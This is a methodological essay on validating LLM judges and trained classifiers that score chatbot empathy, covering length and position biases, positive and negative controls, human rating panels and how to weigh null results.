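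*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* shows how strongly agreement between judges can depend on the criterion. Six LLMs judged GPT-4o-mini's responses to 56 prompts about violence and other obvious harms, and to 300 prompts asking for advice or decisions in areas such as finance. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the judges for the English versions.

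| Criterion | Violence and similar | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Helpful | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Safe | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Gives warnings | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Explains its decision | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Culturally sensitive | 0.03 | 0.19 |

On the violent prompts, the judges agreed very well about refusals, which anyone can see in the text, and hardly at all about cultural sensitivity. Visibility is only part of the explanation, because warnings are also visible and their alpha on the advice prompts was just 0.13. The judges still gave the same answer about those warnings 82% of the time, so alpha may have been low because one label was much more common than the rest.

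For the safety of advice, alpha was close to zero even though the judges gave the same answer 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of this advice unsafe, explaining that an LLM shouldn't give it. One dissenting judge can greatly lower alpha. If five judges always answered "safe" and the sixth always answered "unsafe", 10 of the 15 pairs would agree every time, but alpha would be negative.

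The judges' disagreement seems to come mainly from different definitions of safety rather than from noise. When the answers were translated into five other languages, Haiku's safety verdicts matched across languages 80% of the time, and the other judges' matched at least 87% of the time. Each judge's verdicts matched across languages more often than different judges' verdicts matched each other. The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether Haiku or the others had the better definition.

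A single judge can also use different definitions of the same quality. The researchers read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi and found that its definition of cultural sensitivity varied from any mention of cultural details to signs of stereotyping.

### A purpose-built classifier against GPT-4o and Gemini

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained an empathy classifier and compared it with two LLM judges. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa, on about 45,000 texts with empathy scores. The classifier outputs a probability for each of five empathy levels, and the team calculated an expected level from them.

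GPT-4o wrote an empathic answer and a cold answer to each question, both similar in length and content. GPT-4o-mini added a short neutral answer. Three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and nobody rated more than one answer to the same question. The table shows how often each instrument ranked a pair of answers in the same order as the people's median ratings.

| Instrument | Empathic against cold | Empathic against short neutral |
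|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that general-purpose judges do well when the difference in empathy is large and poorly when it is small. They attribute this to the judges' reliance on broad cues such as fluency and politeness, which can be misleading when the difference is subtle. They argue that a classifier trained on empathy learns to make finer distinctions.

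Both the judges and the classifier did much worse on the subtle pairs. The percentages imply about 300 pairs of each kind, so the classifier beat Gemini on the subtle pairs by 182 to 179, a difference that could easily be chance. The classifier's lead came entirely from factual questions, while Gemini was two pairs ahead on questions about everyday life.

Shi and colleagues also trained three empathy evaluators that predict a number rather than choosing a level. All three scored between 55% and 58% on the subtle pairs, below Gemini. If training on empathy helped with subtle distinctions, these evaluators should have benefited too.

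The scoring rule may also have understated the judges' accuracy, because it counts near-ties as disagreements. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 5 can easily give two answers a 4, while the classifier's decimal scores rarely tie, so some of the judges' apparent errors could come from the coarse scale. If people's own ratings of a pair were nearly tied, the rule would count any judge or classifier as wrong on that pair.

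The classifier and Gemini differed most clearly on the easy pairs, where the classifier got 28 wrong and Gemini got 1 wrong. But the two answers in these pairs also differ greatly in length. An older automatic warmth score was right on only 11.7% of the pairs, far below chance. It rates "Just OK." at 0.187 and a long message of sympathy at 0.091, apparently because the score falls as text gets longer. If so, always choosing the longer answer would get most of these pairs right, so the judges' near-perfect results don't prove that they recognised empathy.

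Shi and colleagues built both the classifier and the test, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. One of the judges, GPT-4o, also rated answers it had written.

The instruments' empathy scores differed much more for another set of answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o gave Llama 3.1 8B's answers an average of 0.65 on everyday questions and 0.21 on factual ones. The classifier's averages were 0.82 and 0.84. Noise mostly cancels out in averages, so it can't explain this gap. GPT-4o may score a purely factual answer as lacking empathy, while the classifier's score may hardly depend on whether an answer is purely factual. People's ratings of the same answers would help settle whether this explanation is right.

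A language-model judge and a trained classifier can disagree about whether a model has become more empathetic. After Shi and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model to adapt its tone to the subject, GPT-4o scored it higher for empathy and the classifier scored it lower.

### Does length affect the score?

Norman and colleagues found that length had almost no effect on which of two answers LLM judges chose. For each of 21 judges, they correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. This is surprisingly low, since people often prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from this result because they used only one pairwise prompt.

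*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a 0.59-point rise in its rubric score. For longer conversations, the rise was as much as 1.23 points. Both figures compare scores that the same judge gave to different answers to the same question.

Both results could be right. A judge choosing between two answers can compare their content directly, whereas a judge rating one answer has to decide what merits a 3 or a 4, and may treat length as a sign of effort. The longer medical answers may also have been better, in which case some of the rise isn't bias.

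The format can't be the whole explanation, because other pairwise studies have found an effect of length. For *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four LLMs summarise 200 news articles and four LLM judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than people did. The same model's correlation in Norman and colleagues' study was 0.010.

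A likely reason is that length matters most when two answers are otherwise similar. The summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study were nearly paraphrases of each other. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called two answers equal but a judge chose one, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. Many MT-Bench pairs probably differ enough in quality for length to matter less.

The order in which summaries are presented can also affect a judge's preference. After Zarei and colleagues made the summaries similar in length, swapping their order reversed one judge's preference in up to 53% of pairs. Two versions of the same chatbot often produce replies of nearly equal quality, so irrelevant influences such as order are a particular danger when measuring small changes.

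Longer text doesn't always score higher. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 between length and rating. In that study, GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models but didn't score higher.

### Emotional words, the prompt and broken text

Emotional vocabulary is harder to treat as a side-influence because it is partly what the instrument should measure. Ana can't easily express sadness for the student without using a word for it. An instrument errs when it gives a reply a higher score for emotional words that don't fit, as the EPITOME classifier did when researchers inserted "I'm sorry" into conversations about software. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by weakening stock apologies and reassurances in their test answers, which may be another reason the subtle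 pairs were so hard. With existing replies, a researcher can count such phrases and check whether an instrument's scores rise with the count more than people's ratings do.

The prompt can affect the score too. A judge that reads a very sad post might rate any reply to it as more empathic. If the transcript includes an instruction telling the chatbot to be compassionate, the judge may score the reply higher because of the instruction. Scoring the replies without the prompt tests for this. If one version of a chatbot still scores higher, the judge's reading of the prompt can't have caused the difference.

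This check works better for warmth than for understanding. A judge can't tell whether Ben's "It must be lonely, hiding this from your parents" shows understanding without knowing what the student wrote. To check understanding, the researcher should keep the student's post and remove only the instructions to the chatbot.

Scores for a quality such as warmth can be meaningless when the text is incoherent. If a chatbot breaks down and writes "I'm here for you" twenty times, a classifier might give the reply the top score for warmth. A judge asked which of two replies is kinder might choose it over a blunt but sensible answer, because nothing in it is unkind. It is better to flag repetition and incoherence separately and report how many replies in each group were affected. Deleting those replies would hide the failures, and the remaining replies might not be typical.

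### Checking for an effect of length

The simplest check is to compare only replies of similar length. Zarei and colleagues did this with a program that counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model with the count, to be rewritten until it fitted the target length. They needed the program because first drafts came within 10% of the target only 7% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. After the rewriting, the longer summary won 57% of the time instead of 74%, and the correlation between length and preference fell from about 0.25 to 0.16.

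When rewriting isn't practical, a researcher can use regression to estimate the effect of length:

score = *a* + *b* × version + *c* × log₂(length)

Version is 0 before retraining and 1 afterwards, and *c* is the rise in score each time the length doubles. Suppose retraining raises a chatbot's average empathy score from 4.2 to 4.6, but its typical reply also grows from 60 words to 120. If *c* is 0.3, length accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4-point increase, and *b* is 0.1. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a similar model for pairwise judging, in which the difference in length between two answers helps predict which one the judge prefers.

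Both methods can remove real empathy along with the bias. If the retrained chatbot's replies are longer because it now asks how the student is feeling, the extra words are part of the improvement. Researchers should therefore report results with and without the adjustment.

Human ratings help to separate a judge's bias toward longer answers from real differences in quality. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of answers to programming questions, subtracted people's scores from the LLM judges' scores and correlated the difference with answer length. The correlation was 0.18, so length explained about 3% of the variation in the difference. The judges scored answers under 100 words 4.9 points lower than people did, and answers of 100 to 300 words 1.2 points lower.

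Comparing LLM judges with people reveals only the part of the judges' preference for length that people don't share. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested models that hold spoken conversations, the measured preference for longer responses was 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people. If the human preference is itself a bias, the comparison will miss most of the judges' bias.

A judge or classifier can also pass all these checks because it hardly responds to any change in the text. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on texts edited to change either the quality being judged or only the style. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes in style but only 0.319 for responding to changes in the quality being judged.

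### Agreement through shared errors

A judge and a classifier can agree because both make the same error, such as scoring replies partly on length. Suppose empathy accounts for 30% of the variance in each one's scores, length for another 30%, and independent noise for the remaining 40%. If empathy and length are unrelated, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.30 + 0.30, or 0.60, and half of that agreement comes from length. Among replies of equal length, the correlation would fall to 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

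The multitrait-multimethod matrix gives some protection against errors that both instruments share. If both give longer texts higher scores on every facet, length will also raise the correlations between different facets scored by different instruments. That is why Campbell and Fiske compare the bold figures with those correlations instead of looking only at how high the bold figures are. But the matrix can't reveal a shared error that affects just one facet, such as both instruments scoring stock sympathy as warmth.

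A second instrument also gives less protection when it is similar to the first. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Agreement between two LLMs given the same prompt is closer to reliability.

In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, three LLMs rated 1,626 occupations on six types of vocational interest. Across models, ratings of the same type correlated at 0.95 on average, and ratings of different types at about −0.06. The paper presents these strong results as evidence of agreement rather than accuracy, because the models had the same prompt and partly overlapping training data.

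A trained classifier and an LLM judge differ more from each other than two LLM judges do, so their agreement is better evidence, but they can still share errors. The classifier may have been trained on ratings from crowdworkers who rewarded stock sympathy, and the LLM may have picked up the same habit from its training text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard because LLM judges may share biases with the models they rate. A researcher studying empathy could have people rate a few hundred of the replies, including some long, cold ones and some short, warm ones. If the classifier and the judge both score the long, cold replies higher and the people don't, the classifier and the judge share an error.

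## Testing an instrument on differences known in advance

Long, cold replies and short, warm ones make good test material because a researcher knows beforehand which should get the higher empathy score. A *positive control* uses replies that differ in empathy, which a working instrument must score differently, and a *negative control* uses replies that don't, which it must score alike. The right answer comes from how the researcher built the replies, so a control can expose an error that a judge, a classifier and a panel of raters all share.

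Psychologists used positive controls long before language models existed. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe a questionnaire on attitudes to the church that was validated by showing that church members and non-churchgoers got different scores. Going to church isn't the same as approving of it, so the two groups' scores should overlap. But finding no difference, they wrote, "would have seriously challenged the test". Psychologists now call this kind of evidence known-groups validity.

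In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to language software. Accuracy on held-out examples often makes a model look better than it is, so they tested specific behaviours instead. One test changes a place name in a sentence and checks that a program's sentiment score stays the same. Another adds a negative phrase and checks that the score doesn't become more positive. The team behind a commercial sentiment program tried the method and found new bugs in a model they had already tested extensively.

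### A coarse check on extreme groups

The easiest control to build is a *separation check* on two groups of replies at opposite extremes. For the student who failed the nursing exam, a pair might be:

- "It must be exhausting to carry this alone. I'm so sorry. What would help tonight?"
- "Exam results are final. Failing twice usually means that you simply didn't study hard enough."

Both replies have 15 words. The researcher collects 50 such pairs, has the instrument score all 100 replies and calculates Cohen's *d*. If the warm replies average 5.8 on a seven-point scale, the cold ones average 2.1 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.9, *d* is 4.1.

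Both groups should answer the same posts, or an instrument could separate them by reacting to the posts. (*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of steering language models towards empathy, compares replies to emotional and neutral prompts, so it has to rule this out separately.)

Passing this test shows that the instrument has *range*, meaning it can register a large difference, and that its scores run in the right direction. The older warmth score that Shi and colleagues tested failed, ranking most of their easy pairs backwards.

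Passing the test doesn't show what the instrument measured. The cold reply above is also blaming and negative, so a program that only measured how positive a text is would probably pass. Very clean separation can even be a warning sign. Cronbach and Meehl say an intelligence-test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would measure little except age. Similarly, a classifier that perfectly separated counsellors' replies from a computer help desk's might be detecting the subject of the conversation.

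Separating two very different groups is also weak evidence that an instrument can detect small differences. The two groups above differ by 3.7 points, whereas retraining a chatbot might add 0.2. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), two LLM judges compared the empathy of replies to patients. Their rankings matched closely when one reply came from a physician and the other from an LLM, but they disagreed more when both came from LLMs. Shi and colleagues' instruments also did worse on subtle pairs than on easy ones.

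### Pairs that differ in one facet

A more demanding control changes one facet of empathy and keeps the other fixed. These two replies contain the same apology and the same number of words, but only the second refers to the student's own situation:

- "I'm so sorry. Going through something like this sounds really hard."
- "I'm so sorry. Hiding this from your parents sounds really hard."

An instrument for understanding should score the second reply higher, and an instrument for warmth should score them about the same. The researcher also needs pairs that do the reverse, with equal understanding and different warmth:

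- "Hiding this from your parents sounds really hard. Thank you for posting."
- "Hiding this from your parents sounds really hard. I feel for you."

Each pair is a positive control for the facet that changed and a negative control for the other. A judge with a halo effect will fail, because its warmth and understanding scores will both rise whichever facet changed.

A pass shows that the instrument can tell the facets apart in wording like this, but it may still be using a shortcut. If the more understanding reply always repeats a word from the post, such as "parents", an instrument could pass by counting shared words. Some pairs should therefore include a reply that mentions the parents without showing any understanding.

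The test also needs enough pairs to distinguish a capable judge from one that guesses. *Detection != Reliable Control* uses 16 pairs that match in warmth and differ in how specific the understanding is. With 20 pairs, a judge that guesses will get 15 or more right only 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. But a judge that is right on 70% of such pairs in the long run will reach 15 only 42% of the time. With 100 pairs and a pass mark of 59, the guessing judge would pass about 4% of the time, and the 70% judge would almost always pass.

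Good pairs are hard to write. One of Shi and colleagues' subtle pairs answers someone who has packed all the forks before a move and can't eat a takeaway. The supposedly cold answer begins "These things happen to everyone", which many people would find comforting. It is also longer than the warm answer, at 68 words against 49, although the team tried to balance length, and only the cold answer suggests eating with a cleaned pen. An instrument that ranks the cold answer higher may therefore not be measuring empathy incorrectly.

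### A ladder for finding the resolution

To find out how small a difference an instrument can register, a researcher can write a series of replies that become more empathic in steps. Each reply here has 16 words:

| Step | Reply to the student |
|---|---|
| 0 | You can usually resit in the spring. The registrar's office posts the exam dates in January. |
| 1 | You can usually resit in the spring. I'm sorry, that sounds like a really hard week. |
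| 2 | You can usually resit in the spring. I'm sorry, hiding this from your parents sounds hard. |
| 3 | You can resit. I'm sorry, hiding this from your parents sounds hard. What scares you most? |

A researcher can write a ladder of replies to a student's post, in which step 1 adds sympathy, step 2 makes it specific and step 3 adds a question about the student's feelings. The researcher does this for many posts and checks how often the instrument puts two replies in the right order. For example, the instrument might be right on 60% of pairs one step apart, 78% of pairs two steps apart and 97% of pairs three steps apart. If the researcher requires 75%, the instrument's resolution is two steps.

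If an instrument reliably orders single pairs of replies two steps apart, that result means little to anyone who hasn't seen the ladder, and the steps may not be equal. Researchers can use human ratings to convert steps into points on a rating scale. If people rate replies two steps apart as differing by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, the instrument can reliably order single pairs that differ by about that much.

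A study can detect smaller differences by averaging many replies. If an instrument is right on 60% of one-step pairs, it detects some of the difference, and averaging enough replies would reveal it. But averaging can't help if the scores don't change, as when Ana's warmer reply still got a 2. So the researcher should test the instrument on the ladder in the same way the study will use it. If the study will compare the average scores of 500 replies from each version of a chatbot, the test should compare the average scores of 500 replies from each of two neighbouring steps.

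Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built a set of answers that rose in general quality by known steps. They wrote ten tasks with five requirements each. A level 3 answer, for example, met the first three requirements, so it contained everything in a level 2 answer and one thing more. They also wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, which a judge should have called ties.

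| Judge | Chose the better answer, one requirement apart | Chose the better answer, five apart | Picked a winner between equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 100% | 26% |

All three would have passed a coarse check. Qwen2.5 14B had the best resolution, but it almost never rated two equally good answers as equal. If a researcher used it to compare two equally empathic chatbots, it would rate one reply higher in nearly every pair, and the study would reach the right result only if those errors cancelled out.

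A ladder works only if people agree on the order of its steps. Usami and colleagues used a checklist to settle the order. People might disagree about the order of an empathy ladder, since some readers might find "What scares you most?" intrusive and prefer the reply without it.

### Duplicates and edits that shouldn't matter

The simplest negative control is to show a judge two copies of the same reply. If Ana's "Oh no, I feel so sad for you. Sending you a big hug." is both reply A and reply B, the judge should call a tie. A judge that rates one reply at a time should give the copies the same score. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical texts "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces in darkness.

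Passing shows that the judge doesn't invent a difference where none exists. A judge that always answers "tie" would pass too.

A judge that calls a tie between identical replies may still pick a winner between equally good replies that are worded differently. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical answers, but it picked a winner in all 60 pairs where the answers met the same requirements in different words. In 58 of those 60 pairs, it chose the answer in the same position after the team swapped the two, so position seems to have decided nearly all of these verdicts. It also picked a winner every time both answers were blank, which matters if a chatbot sometimes returns nothing.

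The next test is to edit a reply without changing how empathetic it is. The researcher could put Ana's two sentences in separate paragraphs, make one of them bold or add a neutral sentence such as "The next exam is in April." A pass shows that this kind of edit doesn't affect the score, but other kinds still might.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the quality being scored. Chen and colleagues point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that making a sentence more formal should affect judgments of its tone but not of how well evidence supports it. If Ana wrote the more formal "I was saddened to learn of your result", she would sound colder. Researchers therefore can't simply borrow another field's list of harmless edits for an empathy test.

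### Invariance and sensitivity in seven judges

An instrument whose scores never change will pass every negative control. For this reason, Chen and colleagues measure two quantities for each judge:

*S* (invariance) = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

*R* (construct sensitivity) = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that gives every text the same verdict scores (1, 0), because its verdict stays the same after both harmless and meaningful edits. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores (0, 1). Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately because both judges would average 0.5, although neither measures anything.

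They tested judges on overclaiming in science, which means stating more than the evidence supports. A language model made one small edit to each sentence. Some edits broadened the claim, for example from one basin to all basins, and others made it more definite, for example by removing "may". The edits meant to be harmless changed the formatting, formality, word order or length. The team used one family of models to make the edits, another to check them and others as judges.

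Human annotators determined which edits were kept. Three read each pair of sentences alongside the evidence, without knowing which sentence the model had edited, and chose the one, if either, that claimed too much. They also had to quote the words that went too far. The team had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. Overall agreement was 85%, and 246 of the 288 meaningful edits were kept.

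Only 96 of the 190 harmless edits remained, because the team had to drop both types that changed length. At first, the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. The team filtered these phrases out, but one annotator still thought that a more precise description changed a sentence's claim, while the other two almost never did. The measured *S* therefore covers formatting, formality and word order, but not length. Padding a supportive reply without changing its empathy may be even harder, since extra words can easily make it sound more caring.

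The judges graded each sentence, and the team converted the grades into verdicts with a cut-off for each judge:

| Judge | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
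| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

The high *S* is partly due to Chen and colleagues' choice to compare the judges at cut-offs where each had an *S* of at least 0.90. A looser cut-off would have raised *R* but lowered *S*. More importantly, at this level of stability, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had confirmed.

The judges' verdicts still changed more often after meaningful edits (31.9%) than after harmless ones (5.5%). They changed after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" becoming "all", but after only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. So a judge that passes a control on one kind of change may still miss another. An empathy judge, for example, might detect an added apology but miss the removal of "only" from "It's only an exam".

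These figures shouldn't be read as estimates for empathy. Judging whether a claim goes too far requires comparing it with evidence, which may be harder than recognising warmth. Chen and colleagues say that a weak set of judges doesn't explain the result. But all seven judges are relatively cheap models, and the best had an *R* six times as high as the worst, so stronger models might do considerably better.

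*R* also counts changes of verdict in either direction. Suppose two judges score 100 replies before and after someone rewrites the replies to be warmer. The first judge's scores rise for 35 replies and fall for 5, while the second's rise for 20 and fall for 20. Both judges have an *R* of 0.40, but the second judge's scores don't indicate which versions are warmer. For empathy, a better measure is the share of scores that move in the right direction minus the share that move in the wrong one, which is 0.30 for the first judge and 0 for the second.

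### Strict prompts that hide real differences

A stricter prompt can stop a judge from preferring one of two equal answers, but it can also make the judge miss real differences. Usami and colleagues tested such a prompt on their ladder, with Qwen2.5 32B as the judge. The rate of false preferences between equal answers fell from 0.258 to 0, but sensitivity to a difference of one requirement fell from 0.940 to 0.500, because the judge now called many of those pairs ties. The test was small, with one judge and ten tasks.

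Their main study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2. For each question, judges compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an exact copy of itself, and then with a rejected answer of similar length. The neutral prompt asked for the better answer, or a tie if the two were about equally good. The strict prompt allowed a winner only if one answer had "a material quality advantage". The table shows how often each judge preferred one of two identical answers, and its verdicts on the 204 real comparisons (102 pairs, each judged in both orders).

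| Judge and prompt | Duplicates preferred | Chose better answer | Tie | Chose worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 162 | 14 | 28 |

One of Qwen2.5's verdicts under the strict prompt was invalid. The prompts look equally good on duplicates alone, but Qwen2.5 chose the better answer 59% of the time under the strict prompt, down from 82%. When it picked a winner, it was slightly more accurate, at 88% rather than 83%. Qwen3.6 had no such gain, because it chose the worse answer more often under the strict prompt.

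The right prompt depends on how much harm each error would do. A company that will replace its chatbot whenever the judge rates the new version higher may want a judge that returns a tie when the difference is unclear. A researcher looking for a small improvement in empathy needs a more sensitive judge, because one that scores most small differences as ties will miss the improvement.

Strict prompts don't always have this effect. Usami and colleagues gave the same 102 questions to two other models, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, and the strict prompt lowered their success rates by only one to three percentage points, to 90% and 87%. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b stated a preference on two of the duplicates. The effect of a prompt therefore needs to be tested on the model it will be used with.

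Even if a judge shows no preference on any of 102 duplicates, its true rate of false preferences could still be as high as 2.9%, at 95% confidence. Usami and colleagues later tested another judge on 485 new questions, and it again showed no preference between duplicates. Under the strict prompt, it chose the better answer 80% of the time, which was enough to pass, but only 38% of the time on questions with precise instructions to follow.

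### When surface form predicts the labels

If existing human labels correlate with length or formatting, a judge can agree with them without measuring the intended quality. Checking a judge against such labels carries this risk, although it seems to take less work than building controls.

To examine how far this applies to public label sets, Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers the labels favour, using only features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

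| Label set | Labels the programs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The range of 55% to 67% covers these four public label sets, not the five that Chen and colleagues report. The fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers, so it has no pairs to predict. "Surface form" is also slightly too strong, because strings of three to five characters can capture parts of meaningful words.

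A judge that matches 80% of MT-Bench's votes is 30 percentage points better than guessing, but only about 13 points better than a program that can't understand either answer. The programs' success doesn't prove that any judge uses the same cues. It also doesn't prove that the human votes are wrong, since the longer answers may have been better.

Trying to remove a cue can also create the opposite one. RewardBench was designed to prevent a judge from succeeding by choosing the longer answer, but in the finished set the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, where the programs did worst, presents every pair in three different styles, so style is a much poorer guide to the right answer.

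Labels are most predictable when they are based on how the texts were produced. Chen and colleagues examined a set in which one text in each pair was preferred by design, and their programs predicted 99.6% of its labels. An empathy dataset could easily have this flaw. If a researcher asks a model for "an empathic reply" and "a neutral reply" and uses those descriptions as labels, the empathic replies will probably be longer and contain more apologies. Before using such a set, the researcher should check how many labels a program can predict from length and the number of times "sorry" appears. If it predicts nearly all of them, the set can't show that a judge recognises empathy.

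### Who decides which reply is more empathic

A control is only as reliable as the claim that its replies differ, or don't differ, in empathy. A computer can verify such claims for some qualities, but not for empathy. Usami and colleagues tested judges on short computer programs and ran every version on every permitted input, so they knew for certain which versions were equivalent and which were faulty. All three judges passed the controls for both duplicates and real differences.

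An edit doesn't always make the difference it was meant to make. Annotators rejected 42 of the edits that Chen and colleagues' model had made to strengthen a claim. Edits meant to turn a single observation into a general rule failed most often, with only 58% succeeding.

Using a language model to approve the pairs creates a different problem, because it leaves only differences that a model can already detect. In an early version of their test, Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if a model confirmed that it had widened the claim. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more definite, each time on the grounds that the sentence had changed but the change didn't matter. A test built this way would have made the judges look more sensitive than they were. Shi and colleagues also used an automatic check to confirm that each warm answer showed more empathy before people rated it, which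 may have removed some of the pairs that are hardest for automatic instruments.

People therefore have to decide, and they make mistakes too. Shi and colleagues noticed that people use the rating scale very differently but tend to agree on which of two answers to the same question is more empathic. Yet the researchers had different people rate the two answers in each pair, to prevent direct comparison. If a strict rater sees the more empathic answer and a generous rater sees the other, the less empathic answer can get the higher score.

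Suppose people's ratings of the same reply have an SD of 1 point, four people rate each reply, and the true difference between two replies is 0.5 points. Each average then has an SD of 1 / √4, or 0.5, and the difference between the two averages has an SD of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. The panel would put the replies in the right order about 76% of the time, so even a perfect instrument would agree with the panel on only that share of such pairs. Some of the disagreement on Shi and colleagues' subtle pairs, where every instrument scored about 60% or less, may therefore come from the human ratings.

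Having the same four people rate both replies would help, because a strict rater would lower both scores. If half the variance in ratings comes from differences in strictness, the panel would be right about 84% of the time with the same number of ratings. Using a separate group of sixteen people for each reply would raise that figure to 92%.

A panel should also take the same tests as the instrument. The researcher can hide exact duplicates among the replies to see whether raters score them alike, add pairs from the two extremes to check that raters are paying attention, and include one-facet pairs to see whether a warmer reply also gets more credit for understanding. *Detection != Reliable Control*, for instance, gave its six raters hand-built calibration pairs as well as replies from the model under study. If the panel can't order a set of subtle pairs consistently, an instrument's failure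 on those pairs is weak evidence against it.

Chen and colleagues applied their 75% threshold to raw agreement among annotators because a threshold on kappa would have removed one of their best negative controls. Annotators agreed on 97.6% of the edits that changed only formality, but kappa was just 0.32 because nearly every answer was "no difference". The team classed types of edit that fell below the threshold as not measurable and left them out. An empathy researcher could likewise leave out pairs that split the panel, though the test would then cover only the clearer cases.

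Cronbach and Meehl warned against assuming that human judgment is better than the test. They imagined checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist who had called an easy-going patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. The psychiatrist's evidence might be no better than the test's. They also gave the example of thermometers, which people first trusted because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. People then found that thermometers gave more regular results than touch did, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. An empathy instrument could likewise turn out to be better than a panel, for example by ordering subtle pairs more consistently and better predicting which replies made their recipients feel understood.

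## When a null result is evidence and when it is a failed measurement

A *null result*, in which a study detects no effect, is evidence against an effect only if a real one would probably have shown up in the scores. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot to sound warmer, and an LLM judge gives nearly the same average score to 500 replies from the old version and 500 from the new one. The retraining may have done nothing, or it may have made the replies warmer and the judge scored them the same as the cooler ones.

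### How much a null result should change a belief

To weigh a null result, a researcher can compare how likely it is if the effect is real with how likely it is if there is no effect:

likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a real effect of a given size, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports an effect when there is none. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Such a study gives a null result 20% of the time if the effect is real and 95% of the time if it isn't, so the ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21. After a null result, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the retraining worked should lower that to about 17%.

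If the instrument cannot detect the effect, the study still produces a significant result by chance 5% of the time and a null result the other 95%, whether or not the effect is real. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so the null result is not evidence for or against the effect.

| Power | Likelihood ratio of a null | Belief in the effect after a null, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
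| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 20% | 0.84 | 46% |
| 5% (blind instrument) | 1.00 | 50% |

A power calculation usually assumes that the instrument works. If the company's researchers think there is a 50% chance that their judge cannot detect this kind of change, the probability of a null despite a real effect is the average of 0.20 and 0.95, or 0.575. The ratio of this to the probability of a null without an effect (0.95) rises to 0.61, so a null lowers their belief in the effect only from 50% to 38%. A positive control can make the same null much stronger evidence without adding replies to the study. If the control makes them 95% sure that the judge can detect the change, the null lowers their belief from 50% to 20%.

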